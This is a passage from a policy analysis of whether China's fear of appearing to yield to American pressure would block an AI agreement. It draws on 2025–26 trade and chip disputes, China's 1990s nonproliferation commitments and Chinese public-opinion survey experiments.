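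The truce weakened in September. Washington added more Chinese companies to the Entity List shortly before and after talks in Madrid. On 29 September it extended the list to any firm at least half owned by listed ones, which brought 20,000 Chinese companies under the controls, according to Caixin (2025). On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths and on some battery and graphite materials. For the first time, it also claimed the right to require licences for certain goods made abroad, if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. It also copied the American 50% ownership rule.

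A senior American official complained to the Financial Times that Beijing could not have written such complex rules in two weeks. Cui largely agrees. In 2019 the Party had called for Chinese laws that apply abroad, and the regulation behind the October measure took effect in December 2024. The American rule therefore probably explains the timing of Beijing's action better than its content. If Beijing prepared the measure for years and then waited for an occasion to use it, it was not simply reacting to a perceived insult.

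Trump responded by threatening a 100% tariff from 1 November. The Commerce Ministry answered, as Moritsugu (2025) reported, "We do not want a tariff war but we are not afraid of one." In the same set of remarks, however, MOFCOM said that the new controls were "not export bans" and that civilian buyers who complied with the rules could get licences. On 30 October, less than three weeks after the threat, Xi and Trump agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea. Its main terms were:

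| Subject | What China gave | What the United States gave |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspended the October controls for a year | Suspended the 50% ownership rule for a year |
| Tariffs | Suspended its retaliatory tariffs | Removed 10 percentage points and kept another 24 suspended |
| Shipping | Suspended its countermeasures for a year | Suspended its port fees for a year |
| Farm goods and drugs | Promised to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year until 2028 and to restrict chemicals used to make fentanyl | Nothing separate, though the 10-point cut came from a tariff imposed over fentanyl |

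Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* notes that the two governments released no joint text, so each could describe the deal in its own way. MOFCOM presented most of it as American steps, each followed by a "corresponding" Chinese one, and credited the result to "equality, respect and mutual benefit". On soybeans, it referred only to expanding agricultural trade and gave no tonnage. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) called the deal a "massive victory" and listed China's promises first. It also said that new Chinese licences would amount to removing mineral controls dating back to 2023, which the Chinese account does not mention. As of December 2026, exporters of the seven metals from April still needed a licence for each case, according to Global Rift.

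The Busan truce is evidence against the strongest version of the claim about yielding, that a public threat by itself makes a deal impossible. Beijing suspended its most ambitious export controls soon after an American president publicly threatened it. But it also won a one-year suspension of the American rule it had most recently protested. The truce does not show whether Beijing would have accepted the same economic benefits in a form that looked one-sided.

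Chinese officials continued to describe the arrangement as an exchange. China Daily's *Export control* (2025) reports that when Washington formally paused its ownership rule, the Commerce Ministry called this an important step in carrying out the two sides' agreement. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that Beijing extended its own pause in November 2026 to 10 January 2027. The American pause ends on the same day. Matching dates make it harder for critics in either country to say that their government moved first, and they let each government retaliate immediately if the other does not renew.

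### The H20 and the word "addicted"

In July 2025 Washington offered to let China buy Nvidia's H20 chip again, after blocking sales in April. Nvidia announced on 14 July that the Trump administration would grant licences. The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the H20 was only America's "fourth best" chip and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", as quoted by Tom's Hardware. "Addicted" was a poor choice of word for a country whose schoolbooks begin the century of humiliation with a war over British opium.

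The Financial Times reported that some of China's senior leaders found the remark "insulting". According to Notebookcheck's summary of the story, three government bodies worked together to discourage purchases. Within a week, the internet regulator had informally told companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba to stop placing new orders, citing security. On 31 July it summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chips could be tracked or switched off remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips have no such "backdoors", according to Fortune (2025).

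This is the best evidence from these years that wounded pride affected a Chinese decision about technology, but the newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and other outlets disagree about how much it had found. Il Sole 24 Ore's *China against Nvidia's Ai chips after Lutnick's 'offensive' statements* presents the remark as the motive for the restrictions. Tom's Hardware says that it intensified a move away from foreign chips that had begun years earlier. The timing doesn't settle the question, because Lutnick spoke one day after Nvidia's announcement, and any response by Beijing to the return of the H20 would also have come after the insult.

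Lutnick's interview gave Beijing a reason to refuse the H20 out of self-interest as well as pride. Quartz quotes him as saying that Washington wanted to stay "one step ahead of what they can build, so they keep buying our chips". Even a Chinese official who took no offence could conclude that cheap access to the H20 was meant to deprive Chinese chipmakers of customers.

Cui's account suggests that Beijing acted out of interest. He believes that between July and August the government stopped hoping for looser controls and began to emphasise chip security and the protection of domestic firms. He lists several American causes for this change, including bills in Congress that, as he describes them, would require exported chips to carry tracking systems and later a remote shutdown feature. The bills dated from May, two months before Lutnick's interview, so the regulator's questions to Nvidia had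 some basis. Cui also cites a congressman's proposal in August to let China buy chips only slightly better than its own, while keeping China's total computing power below 10% of America's. His long list of grievances doesn't mention the word "addicted", although he had plenty of reason to include it.

In September the internet regulator asked companies to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (Gordon, 2025) connected the request to Beijing's efforts to promote Chinese chips. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a collection of expert comments from that month, suspected that Beijing was also pressing Nvidia to gain leverage over its chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom Trump seemed to listen to.

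### H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong

In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200, which provided a better test of Beijing's motives. If Beijing had rejected the H20 mainly because Washington was offering an inferior chip, it should have been more willing to accept the H200, although the 25% fee could still have caused offense.

Beijing mostly kept Nvidia's H200 chips out of China even though Chinese companies wanted them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, says that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large imports. Several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Unofficial sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The increase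 gives a rough idea of how much more Beijing was willing to make Chinese companies pay for the sake of self-reliance.

In July, however, officials reportedly told companies that they could apply for limited numbers of H200s to train AI models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese processors for running the finished models. Chinese chips still could not match the H200, which is especially useful for training. Beijing was therefore admitting foreign chips where it most needed them and reserving the rest of the market for its own manufacturers, a division that pride does little to explain.

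It would also have objected to the RTX Pro 5500, a weaker Nvidia card that complies with American export rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of them, worth over $35 billion at list price. The orders don't guarantee import approval, and Beijing could still stop the cards at the border. But three companies that depend on the government's goodwill would probably not have ordered so many if officials considered it a disgrace to buy a deliberately weakened American product.

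Security fears explain less of the H200 policy than of the H20 policy. An official who thought Washington could switch off an H200 would hardly want China's most advanced models to depend on it, even for training, but could accept a limited number, since losing them would slow Chinese companies without stopping them. This reasoning reflects a fear of dependence more than of spying, and it fits Xi's speeches on core technology.

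Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of its licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it was no longer shipping them but did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). This matters for American negotiators who hope to exchange chips for Chinese promises on AI safety, because Beijing has been turning away most of what they would offer. Beijing still objects when Washington restricts its access to chips, and in the same week as Kress's statement it threatened countermeasures over the rule on renting chips abroad.

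### TikTok's sale under an American law

TikTok is the clearest concession of the three. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that required ByteDance, its Chinese owner, to sell TikTok's American business or see the app banned. The demand was public, had a deadline, and applied to one of the few Chinese products that ordinary Americans use every day. Beijing could block a sale because it had restricted exports of recommendation algorithms since 2020, and it had long insisted that ByteDance would not sell.

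Trump said in April 2025 that a TikTok deal had been close until China backed out over his new tariffs, and that a small tariff cut would revive it within minutes. If his account is right, China's refusal fits the claim that Beijing avoids appearing to yield to American pressure, but it also fits ordinary bargaining for better terms.

The two sides announced a framework for the sale of TikTok in September, after the highest tariffs had ended. Beijing's official account said that China had not compromised on principle and would handle approvals under Chinese law and "in line with the intentions of Chinese companies". A ChinaFile contributor who highlighted this wording thought it gave Beijing room to manoeuvre without looking weak. The wording presents the sale as a private company's decision that the state only reviews. On 25 September Trump signed an order approving the deal. China did not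 confirm the deal, and it imposed restrictions on six American companies the same day.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time of the Busan truce that China had approved TikTok's transfer. China's Commerce Ministry promised only to "properly resolve issues related to TikTok", after mentioning American commitments on investment in the same sentence. The sale closed in January 2026. ByteDance kept just under 20% of the joint venture that took over the American app, and three investors, including the American software company Oracle, took 15% each. Beijing could point out that ByteDance had licensed its algorithm to the venture rather than selling it, but the company had still given up control, as the American law demanded.

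Beijing gave up little of material value by conceding on TikTok, and the concession probably did it little political damage at home. The same ChinaFile contributor observed that people in China see TikTok as an offshoot of a short-video app that private entrepreneurs started with a lot of American money, not as a national champion like Huawei. The TikTok case shows that Beijing can meet a public American demand, but an agreement to limit China's strongest AI models would involve technology that Xi has spent a decade calling vital.

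### Looking weak to Washington

Beijing retaliated with rare earths because American industry needed them. It turned away most of the chips that Washington offered in the hope of keeping China dependent, and it compromised over TikTok and at Busan once it could describe the result as mutual. A leader worried about his reputation at home might do all of this, but so might one who cared only about leverage and industry. We do not know of any case here in which Beijing gave up an agreement it wanted because it feared the domestic reaction. The closest is Nvidia's H20 chip, but Beijing had good commercial reasons to refuse it apart from the insult.

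Domestic politics can also favour a deal. Another ChinaFile contributor thought Xi wanted Trump to visit Beijing partly to show people at home that he could manage a difficult relationship with Washington. If so, an agreement between equals would be an achievement for him as well as a risk.

The cases also suggest that, apart from any concern about the Chinese public, Beijing avoids looking weak to deter further American pressure. The contributor who analysed Beijing's wording on TikTok thought it was meant to avoid encouraging more American coercion, and Cui says that China retaliates to deter further harm. If Beijing worries that each concession will invite another demand, keeping an AI agreement out of the Chinese press will not help much, because Washington will still know what Beijing conceded. A matching American concession would help with both Washington and the Chinese public.

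Busan is therefore a better model for an AI agreement than the TikTok sale. Each government could adopt the same restriction on the same day, announce it as its own policy and let it lapse if the other side stopped complying. A pause in AI training would be harder to reverse, though, because China can restore its rare earth controls with a single announcement, but a Chinese laboratory that had stopped training larger models for a year could not recover the lost time.

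## Restraints that China accepted from the 1990s on

Tariffs and export licences are easy to restore, so the 2025 deals are weak evidence of whether Beijing would accept a lasting limit on a technology it values. Its record on weapons is better evidence. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China’s Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, count three major arms control treaties that China signed in the 1990s after attacking them for years. China also made promises directly to Washington about what it would sell to Pakistan and Iran.

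The most detailed account of these talks is Medeiros's doctoral thesis, *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002). He interviewed American and Chinese officials, most of whom he does not name. He later advised President Obama on Asia.

### Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Solidarity with the Third World had helped keep China out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but by the late 1980s Egypt, Vietnam, North Korea and Saudi Arabia had all joined. Chinese officials began debating membership around 1987. They noticed that joining would require almost nothing new of China, since it could keep its arsenal and had already made most of the required promises separately.

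After the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, China's leaders also wanted to escape diplomatic isolation. In June 1991 France announced that it would join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would leave China as the only declared nuclear power outside it. Medeiros thinks this affected only the timing of Beijing's decision. China announced that August that it intended to join, during a visit by Japan's prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, the first G7 leader to come since Tiananmen. Japan provided about 70% of China's development aid and had suspended much of it. Washington had also wanted China to join, and had made membership a condition of nuclear trade. Announcing the decision to Kaifu let Beijing do what Washington wanted without appearing to yield to it.

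Zou Yunhua, a Chinese colonel and arms control expert, had made the argument in a foreign affairs journal in 1990. She wrote that the treaty still had "inadequacies" but had gained one of the largest memberships of any arms control agreement. She described China as responding to changes in the world.

China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, and a serious dispute over its compliance followed within four years. A subsidiary of its state nuclear company had sold 5,000 ring magnets, parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, to an unsafeguarded Pakistani laboratory, meaning one closed to international inspectors. For three months Washington approved no export loans for projects in China while it considered heavier sanctions. The Foreign Ministry never admitted the sale. On 11 May 1996 it stated that "China does not provide assistance to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities".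 This wording presented a new promise as existing policy. Chinese officials confirmed privately that the promise covered ring magnets.

This arrangement kept p very low and still gave American officials a specific assurance. Its weakness was that the public text did not define "assistance". Still, American officials said seventeen months later that they had no basis to conclude that China had broken the promise (The White House, *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials*, 1997).

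### Three missile promises

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement whose members restrict exports of missiles that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km. China had no part in writing it. Chinese officials complained that it restricted missiles, which their companies could sell competitively, but not the strike aircraft that the United States sold.

In June 1991 the first Bush administration imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies for exporting technology for the M-11 missile to Pakistan. That November, Secretary of State James Baker offered to lift them if China accepted the limits of the Missile Technology Control Regime. Chinese negotiators changed "will observe" to "intends to observe", and the Foreign Ministry then announced only that China "may consider observing" the limits. Bush had to ask Premier Li Peng in person for a written commitment. A secret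 letter arrived in February 1992, and Washington lifted the sanctions that month.

China broke the promise within a year. In November 1992 it delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan, according to a former head of the CIA's nonproliferation centre. Medeiros thinks this was probably retaliation for Bush's decision in September to sell 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. Deng Xiaoping had defended compromise with Washington against hardliners, and the sale strengthened their case weeks before a Party Congress. If Medeiros is right, a concession can hurt a leader politically long after he makes it, when the other government embarrasses him over something else. Chinese officials also had a technical excuse, because they advertised the M-11 as carrying 800 kg for 290 km, just short of the 300 km limit. With a 500 kg warhead it could fly farther than that.

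Washington imposed new sanctions in August 1993. That summer American ships and aircraft followed a Chinese cargo vessel, the *Yinhe*, which the CIA wrongly believed was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Jiang Zemin, China's president, personally assured the American ambassador that it was not. Inspectors in Saudi Arabia found nothing, but Washington did not apologise, and Chinese television showed the inspection nationwide. In the autumn Washington offered to waive the sanctions in return for a firmer promise on missiles, but Beijing did not respond.

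In October 1994, China accepted an exchange similar to the one it had refused, agreeing not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kg for 300 km, whatever their advertised range. The main change since the refusal was that President Clinton had stopped tying China's normal trade terms to its human rights record. Medeiros concludes that Chinese leaders were willing to deal once they no longer thought their core interests were under threat. Because the terms were similar and the public pressure had eased, comparing the two decisions comes close to isolating the effect of the fear of yielding. However, between the two decisions, Washington had also approved sales of a supercomputer and two satellites, and China had already delivered the M-11s.

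China stopped selling complete missiles of this class, but its companies helped Pakistan build a factory to make its own. In 1995 Chinese officials explained that they had never accepted the list of components attached to the MTCR.

China made the third promise in a Foreign Ministry statement on 21 November 2000, reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000). China said it had "no intention to assist, in any way, any country" in developing missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and that it would publish export controls "based on its own missile non-proliferation policy". Arms Control Association's *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* points out that the statement repeats the MTCR's range and payload limits without mentioning the MTCR. On the same day, Washington waived sanctions for earlier exports and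 resumed work on licences for launching American satellites on Chinese rockets. Beijing also wanted a good start with the next American president, whoever won the disputed election.

By September 2001 Washington was imposing sanctions again, over missile parts for Pakistan. Beijing denied the sale and argued that its third promise did not cover old contracts. In August 2002 it nonetheless published the promised controls, a regulation of 24 articles that required missile exporters to obtain a licence, according to the Arms Control Association. Unlike the first two promises, the third produced a rule that Chinese officials could enforce as their own law.

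### Iran and the charge of capitulation

China's nuclear trade with Iran was legal, since Iran belonged to the NPT and accepted inspections. Washington asked Beijing to end the trade completely, which was more than the treaty required.

In April 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher pressed Foreign Minister Qian Qichen to cancel the sale of two large reactors to Iran. The timing was poor because governments were about to decide whether to extend the NPT and China was presenting itself as a leader of the developing countries. Qian answered that no international law prohibited such cooperation. In September, after the NPT conference, he told Christopher that the sale was "suspended for the time being". China blamed financial and technical difficulties, and the two governments discussed how it could withdraw from the contract without losing face. Beijing had also given "technical reasons"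 for dropping the sale of a smaller reactor in 1992, shortly before a close vote in Congress on China's trade terms.

In October 1997, during a state visit to Washington, Jiang agreed to end all nuclear cooperation with Iran once China had finished two minor projects. He also cancelled a plant for converting uranium, which American officials considered an essential step towards a bomb. Chinese diplomats did not want to name a third country on paper, and after long argument the two sides settled on confidential written assurances that members of Congress could read in private. The Los Angeles Times' *East and West Still Divided Despite Summit* reported that the assurances were in a letter from Qian to Secretary of State Madeleine Albright. The public joint statement, reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-China Summit* (1997), described peaceful nuclear cooperation between the two countries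 as a "mutual interest". American officials told reporters about the Iran promise the same day, so only its wording stayed secret.

In return, Clinton activated a 1985 agreement that let American companies sell nuclear technology to China. Medeiros doubts this was decisive. China was cutting back its plans for nuclear power, had already bought reactors from other countries, and bought none from the United States in the next few years. He thinks Jiang mainly wanted a successful visit, the first by a Chinese president in twelve years, and American agreement to build towards a "constructive strategic partnership". One American negotiator speculated that China had also come to see the danger of a nuclear-armed Iran.

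Jiang made the concession over objections from the military and the defence industry. Military experts told Medeiros in 2000 that both groups saw it as "capitulation" to cancel nuclear and cruise missile deals with Iran because the Americans had demanded it. This is some of the best available evidence that powerful people in China object to yielding in itself, although these groups were also losing Iran as a customer. But they could not stop Jiang, who had just removed a rival at a Party Congress and presided over the return of Hong Kong. Xi has a firmer hold on the military than Jiang had, so similar critics should find it even harder to punish him for an AI agreement.

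Jiang's promise also held, at least at first. The CIA's regular reports from 1997 to 2001 found that China was keeping it.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Obama and Xi each promised that his government would not steal trade secrets through hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to help its companies compete. The promises did not cover ordinary espionage. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in 2014, and in the weeks before Xi's state visit American officials told reporters that they were preparing sanctions. Xi sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate. Obama held back the sanctions, and Xi's visit went ahead undisturbed.

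The pledge was easy to explain in China because the government had always denied commercial hacking. Xi could present the pledge as existing policy and add that China was itself a victim of hackers. Two months later the leaders of the G20, which includes China, endorsed the same rule, so China's commitment was no longer only to the United States.

In 2016 the American security company FireEye reported fewer break-ins by groups it believed to be based in China, but it dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, before the pledge. Xi's reorganisation of the military at the time may explain part of the decline. By 2018 Washington was accusing China of breaking the agreement, and that December American prosecutors charged two hackers whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations. Because it had never admitted to the hacking, it could promise to stop without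 embarrassment, but it could also resume the hacking and deny it again.

### The test ban and two explanations of restraint

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty had allowed. China carried out one or two tests a year while governments negotiated the treaty in Geneva from 1994 to 1996, according to *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice* (Johnson 2013). China held its last acknowledged test in July 1996, announced its own moratorium and signed the treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature. Like the United States, China has not ratified it. American officials have since accused China of small secret tests, which Beijing denies.

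Scholars disagree about why China accepted such limits. In *Reluctant restraint*, Medeiros (2007) credits American diplomacy with a large and lasting influence. His earlier thesis argues that threats and rewards worked best when Chinese officials already accepted a rule as legitimate, when the government could enforce it, and when China's leaders badly wanted better relations with Washington. By the late 1990s all three conditions held for nuclear exports, but most Chinese officials who dealt with missiles thought the MTCR was unfair and increasingly linked missile exports to American arms sales to Taiwan.

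Johnston's *Social States* examines why governments cooperate when it does not serve their material power. He studies three ways that taking part in international institutions can change behaviour: officials copy others, seek praise and avoid disgrace, or are persuaded. The test ban is his hardest case, because the treaty limited China's weapons when China was far behind the United States, and nobody offered it a large reward for signing. He argues that China signed because it cared about its standing and did not want to be among the few governments blocking a popular treaty.

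The timing supports Medeiros's account of exports to Iran and Pakistan. China sent its missile letter in the same month that Washington lifted sanctions, and it dropped the first Iranian reactor just before a vote that could have damaged its trade. Johnston better explains China's decision to sign the test ban. If Wu is right that the treaty held back new Chinese warhead designs, China made a real sacrifice by signing. A sceptic can reply that China had first finished the tests it needed most, which would have made the sacrifice smaller.

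Medeiros's and Johnston's accounts overlap in the case of Iran. By Medeiros's description, Jiang gave up valuable sales largely for a state visit and a flattering name for the relationship, so Washington was using status as a reward. Applied to AI, Medeiros's account implies that Washington has to offer Beijing something, while Johnston's implies that it should bring in other governments, especially those of developing countries, whose criticism Beijing dislikes. With those governments involved, China's concern for its image would favor accepting restraints, because refusing would make it look irresponsible.

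### Conditions that recur

Four conditions recur in these cases: other countries accepted the same rule, Beijing could present the limit as its own decision, Beijing received a reward, and Beijing had already finished the restricted activity or did not need to give it up.

| Restraint | Did the same rule bind others? | Form | Reward | Finished or exempt? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, 1992 | Yes | Treaty | Japanese aid, less isolation | Arsenal exempt | Dispute over magnets for Pakistan |
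| Missiles, 1992 | MTCR members only | Secret letter | End of sanctions | No | Broken within a year |
| Missiles, 1994 | MTCR members only | Joint statement | End of sanctions | M-11s already delivered | Kept for complete missiles, not for parts |
| Test ban, 1996 | Yes | Treaty, after China's own moratorium | Standing | Test series just finished | No acknowledged tests |
| Iran, 1997 | No | Confidential letter | State visit, nuclear trade | No | Kept at least until 2001 |
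| Missiles, 2000 | MTCR members only | Ministry statement, then regulation | Sanctions waived, satellite launches | No | New dispute within a year |
| Hacking, 2015 | Yes | Matching public promises | No sanctions | No, but always denied | Fewer attacks, then renewed accusations |

The Iran promise shows that Beijing can accept and keep a limit when most of these conditions are missing. It was bilateral, China gave up sales it still wanted to make, and everyone knew that Washington had asked for it. It was also unusually specific, and Washington could stop nuclear trade if China broke it. Vague wording made the missile promises easier for Beijing to accept, but also easier for Chinese exporters to evade. An AI agreement could combine a general public statement with precise private terms, as the ring magnet settlement did. Chinese AI companies would still need published rules to follow. Beijing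 issued such rules for nuclear exports in 1997, adopting its own regulations with a control list identical to that of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which it had not joined.

The fourth condition would be the hardest for a freeze on AI to meet. China could finish a series of nuclear tests and then stop, but its AI developers are still trying to catch up, and their work has no obvious end point. The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons was easier to accept because it did not require China to abandon any known programme.

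China accepted the restraint in all seven cases, so they cannot show that the four conditions caused it to accept. If rewards were as common among the requests China refused as among those it accepted, they would not explain its decisions. Refusals are harder to count, because a request that Beijing turns down in private leaves no treaty or press release, but Medeiros records a few. In 1998 Washington offered to support Chinese membership of the MTCR and allow more satellite launches if China stopped a range of missile exports, and Beijing rejected the offer. The same year it turned down a proposal to end missile cooperation with Iran in return for an American promise not to sell Taiwan the most advanced missile defences, because it wanted Washington to withhold all missile defences. Both offers included a reward. In the second case Beijing asked for more, which looks more like bargaining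 than fear of appearing weak.

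## Surveys and survey experiments on backing down

Researchers can't easily tell from Beijing's past decisions whether its leaders feared the reaction at home, because the terms, timing and publicity of an agreement usually change together. In a survey experiment, they can change one of these at a time by giving randomly chosen groups slightly different stories about a crisis and asking whether people approve of what the government did. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in approval between large groups must come from the stories.

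### Broken threats and promises

Li and Chen (2018), in *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults in three rounds in 2014 and 2015. In the first two rounds, 3,261 people read that one country had invaded its neighbour. Some were told that China stayed out, and others that it threatened to intervene, or sent forces, and then backed down. The story came from an American study by Michael Tomz, so Li and Chen could compare the Chinese and American publics.

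| What the government did before backing down | Rise in disapproval in China, in percentage points | Rise in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened to use force | 12 | 16 |
| Displayed force | 7.5 | 16 |
| Used force without casualties | 6.8 | 23 |
| Used force and suffered casualties | 13 | 32 |

The table compares each story with the one in which the government stayed out. An empty threat raised disapproval of the Chinese government almost as much as it did for the American one, although in the first round alone, with about 1,000 people, the rise was only 5.6 points, which could be due to chance. Americans became more critical the further their government had gone before retreating, but Chinese respondents did not, perhaps because they gave their government some credit for showing force. Most of the extra disapproval in China came from people who would otherwise have been neutral,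 so the government lost few of its supporters.

The third round used a more realistic story about a UN peacekeeping mission. Disapproval rose by 7.3 points if China promised troops but never sent them, and by 10 points if it withdrew them halfway through. When China kept its promise, people judged it the same as if it had never made one, even though the mission failed in every version. Of those who disapproved and explained why, 62% mentioned damage to China's reputation.

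These figures concern broken promises, so they do not estimate how much yielding to Washington's demands would harm Beijing. But if China signed an AI agreement, the same concern for reputation would give people a reason to want the government to keep it.

Weiss and Dafoe's *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* reports two experiments on Chinese opinion about territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical crisis, and the other reminded people of recent events. People disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing. Chinese officials could therefore probably denounce American "hegemony" in AI and sign an agreement a month later. Signing would be riskier if they had publicly ruled out that particular agreement.

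### Which justifications work

Quek and Johnston came closest to testing whether American pressure itself makes a concession unpopular. In 2015 they gave Chinese respondents a hypothetical conflict with Japan in which China's leader backed down, and varied the reason. As Quek and Johnston (2017) report in *Can China Back Down?*, people approved more of the leader than they did of a plain concession if he did one of four things:

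- promised economic sanctions instead of force
- said that China is a peaceful nation
- pointed out what a conflict would cost China's development
- accepted mediation by the United Nations

When the Chinese leader backed down because the United States threatened military action, approval was lower than for the plain concession, especially among nationalists and hawks. China gave way in every version, so the result supports the claim that people object to yielding to Washington and not only to what China loses. It also suggests that a UN body could make the same limit on AI easier to accept. But an American military threat is much more frightening than a request to test AI models, and people may have disapproved partly because they thought a leader who gave in to one threat would invite more.

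Weiss and Dafoe also found that people approved more when the government justified present restraint by promising future success, and when it reminded them of past injustice by foreign powers. The second result is surprising if one assumes that the memory of the century of humiliation only makes it harder for Chinese leaders to back down. A leader who has signed an AI agreement could use both arguments, saying that China has suffered from foreign bullying and that the agreement gives it time to make sure this never happens again.

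China's leader could also call the agreement a victory. *Win-Win Deescalation* (Koo and Quek 2024) reports an experiment, run during the trade war, in which some ways of claiming victory reduced the political damage to the Chinese government from backing down. When Washington made the same claims about itself, it could undo some of the benefit, even if Washington was the one backing down. By this logic, the White House made the Busan truce harder for Beijing to defend at home when it called the truce a "massive victory". An American president who wants China to keep an AI agreement should probably boast about it less.

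The government can also try to calm anti-foreign feeling directly. In national experiments summarised on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, Chan and Quek tested the kind of persuasive messages the government uses. The messages made people more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, though they did not always change how people felt about it. They worked less well on highly patriotic people, unless those people could clearly see that the government was trying to persuade them.

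Matching concessions seem to help too. In April and May 2023, political scientists gave 1,601 Chinese citizens different stories about the end of a trade war. In half of the stories, China moved first by removing tariffs on $100 billion of American goods. If Washington then did the same, 76% approved of how China had handled the situation. Approval fell to 67% if Washington removed half as much, and to 63% if it did nothing. Most people approved even when China got nothing in return, although in this story China had not been threatened.

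### Reputation against economic loss

Defiance is popular partly because people do not always feel the losses it causes. In *Harnessing the Masses*, Yue (2021) surveyed more than 3,000 Chinese citizens in August 2018 and January 2019, before and after the trade war fully escalated. Respondents read about outcomes in which China either stood firm or backed down. Yue then estimated how much their approval depended on their beliefs about China's reputation for resolve and about economic losses.

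Standing firm raised the government's approval through beliefs about reputation and lowered it through worries about the economy. The economic effect was at most a fifth as large as the reputational effect in August, but about half as large by January. Among people with a more favourable view of the United States, the two effects were nearly equal, so they almost cancelled out. These estimates are less secure than a simple comparison of groups, because Yue could randomly assign the outcomes but not what people believed about them.

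If Beijing refused to limit AI, ordinary people would notice no losses unless Washington tied the limit to tariffs or chips. The main downside would be a greater risk of an accident that might never happen. Public opinion on AI may therefore resemble opinion in August 2018 more than in January 2019, with pride mattering much more than losses. An accident that hurt people in China could change that quickly.

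Recent American restrictions also make Chinese people less supportive of cooperation. Steinberg and Tan (2023), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, ran three experiments in China and found that reminding people of American protectionism reduced their support for trade and had a similar effect on their support for technology cooperation. This is some evidence that a new chip rule can make an AI agreement less popular, but people may have turned against cooperation because they wanted to retaliate or trusted Washington less, rather than because they feared national humiliation.

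In another experiment, researchers reminded some Chinese internet users of US–China competition in AI and others of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports that the reminders made people more willing to share personal data. Thinking about the rivalry might also make them reluctant to see Chinese AI slowed down, though the researchers did not ask about that.

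### How nationalistic the public is

Johnston used surveys of Beijing residents from 1998 to 2015 to test foreign commentators' common assumption that Chinese nationalism keeps rising and leaves Beijing less room to compromise. He found it inaccurate, according to the Rising Powers Initiative. ChinaFile's *Surprise Findings* reports in its title that young people were becoming less nationalistic. The surveys covered one city and ended before the chip controls, but few others asked comparable questions over such a long period.

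In *How Hawkish Is the Chinese Public?*, Weiss (2019) used five surveys of citizens, internet users and elites that asked about foreign policy as well as national identity. She found that Chinese attitudes were more hawkish than dovish, and that young people might be more hawkish than their elders even if they were no more nationalistic. A person can think China is no better than other countries and still want it to be tough with Washington.

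More recent polls suggest that opinion has hardened. China Focus (2025), a Carter Center publication, found support for coercive military action short of war. In 2026, *Public opinion in China is hardening on America and Taiwan* reported that almost three-quarters of survey respondents saw the United States as a security threat, while views were more evenly split in 2024. About 62% backed retaliation in the trade war even if it was costly to China. China Focus' *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* adds that people preferred restrictions on rare earths to any other retaliation.

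Only 4% of respondents supported negotiating over American export controls on chips. That figure may overstate opposition to a deal that trades chips for AI safety, because respondents seem to have been ranking possible responses to the controls, and someone who would rather restrict rare earths first may still welcome talks later. Beijing both restricted rare earths and held talks in 2025. Nick Zeller, a co-author of the survey, said that people "are demanding a relationship of equals". An agreement with the same obligations for both countries could satisfy that demand.

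Other answers are milder. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* reports that 61% favoured a mix of cooperation and containment. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) describes a public that supports military build-ups but is "not willing to militarily intervene in active conflicts". People who want to retaliate over tariffs may still want joint tests of dangerous AI models, but we cannot learn whether they do from questions about tariffs or Taiwan.

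American criticism also seems to do less harm than American threats. Gueorguiev's *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* found that internet users were outwardly furious when foreigners criticised China's values but were unlikely to change their views on relations with the United States. Many believed that Western countries feared China's rise and wanted to contain it, so they might suspect an American safety proposal of being a trap before they worried about how it would make China look.

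### Schooling and trust in the government

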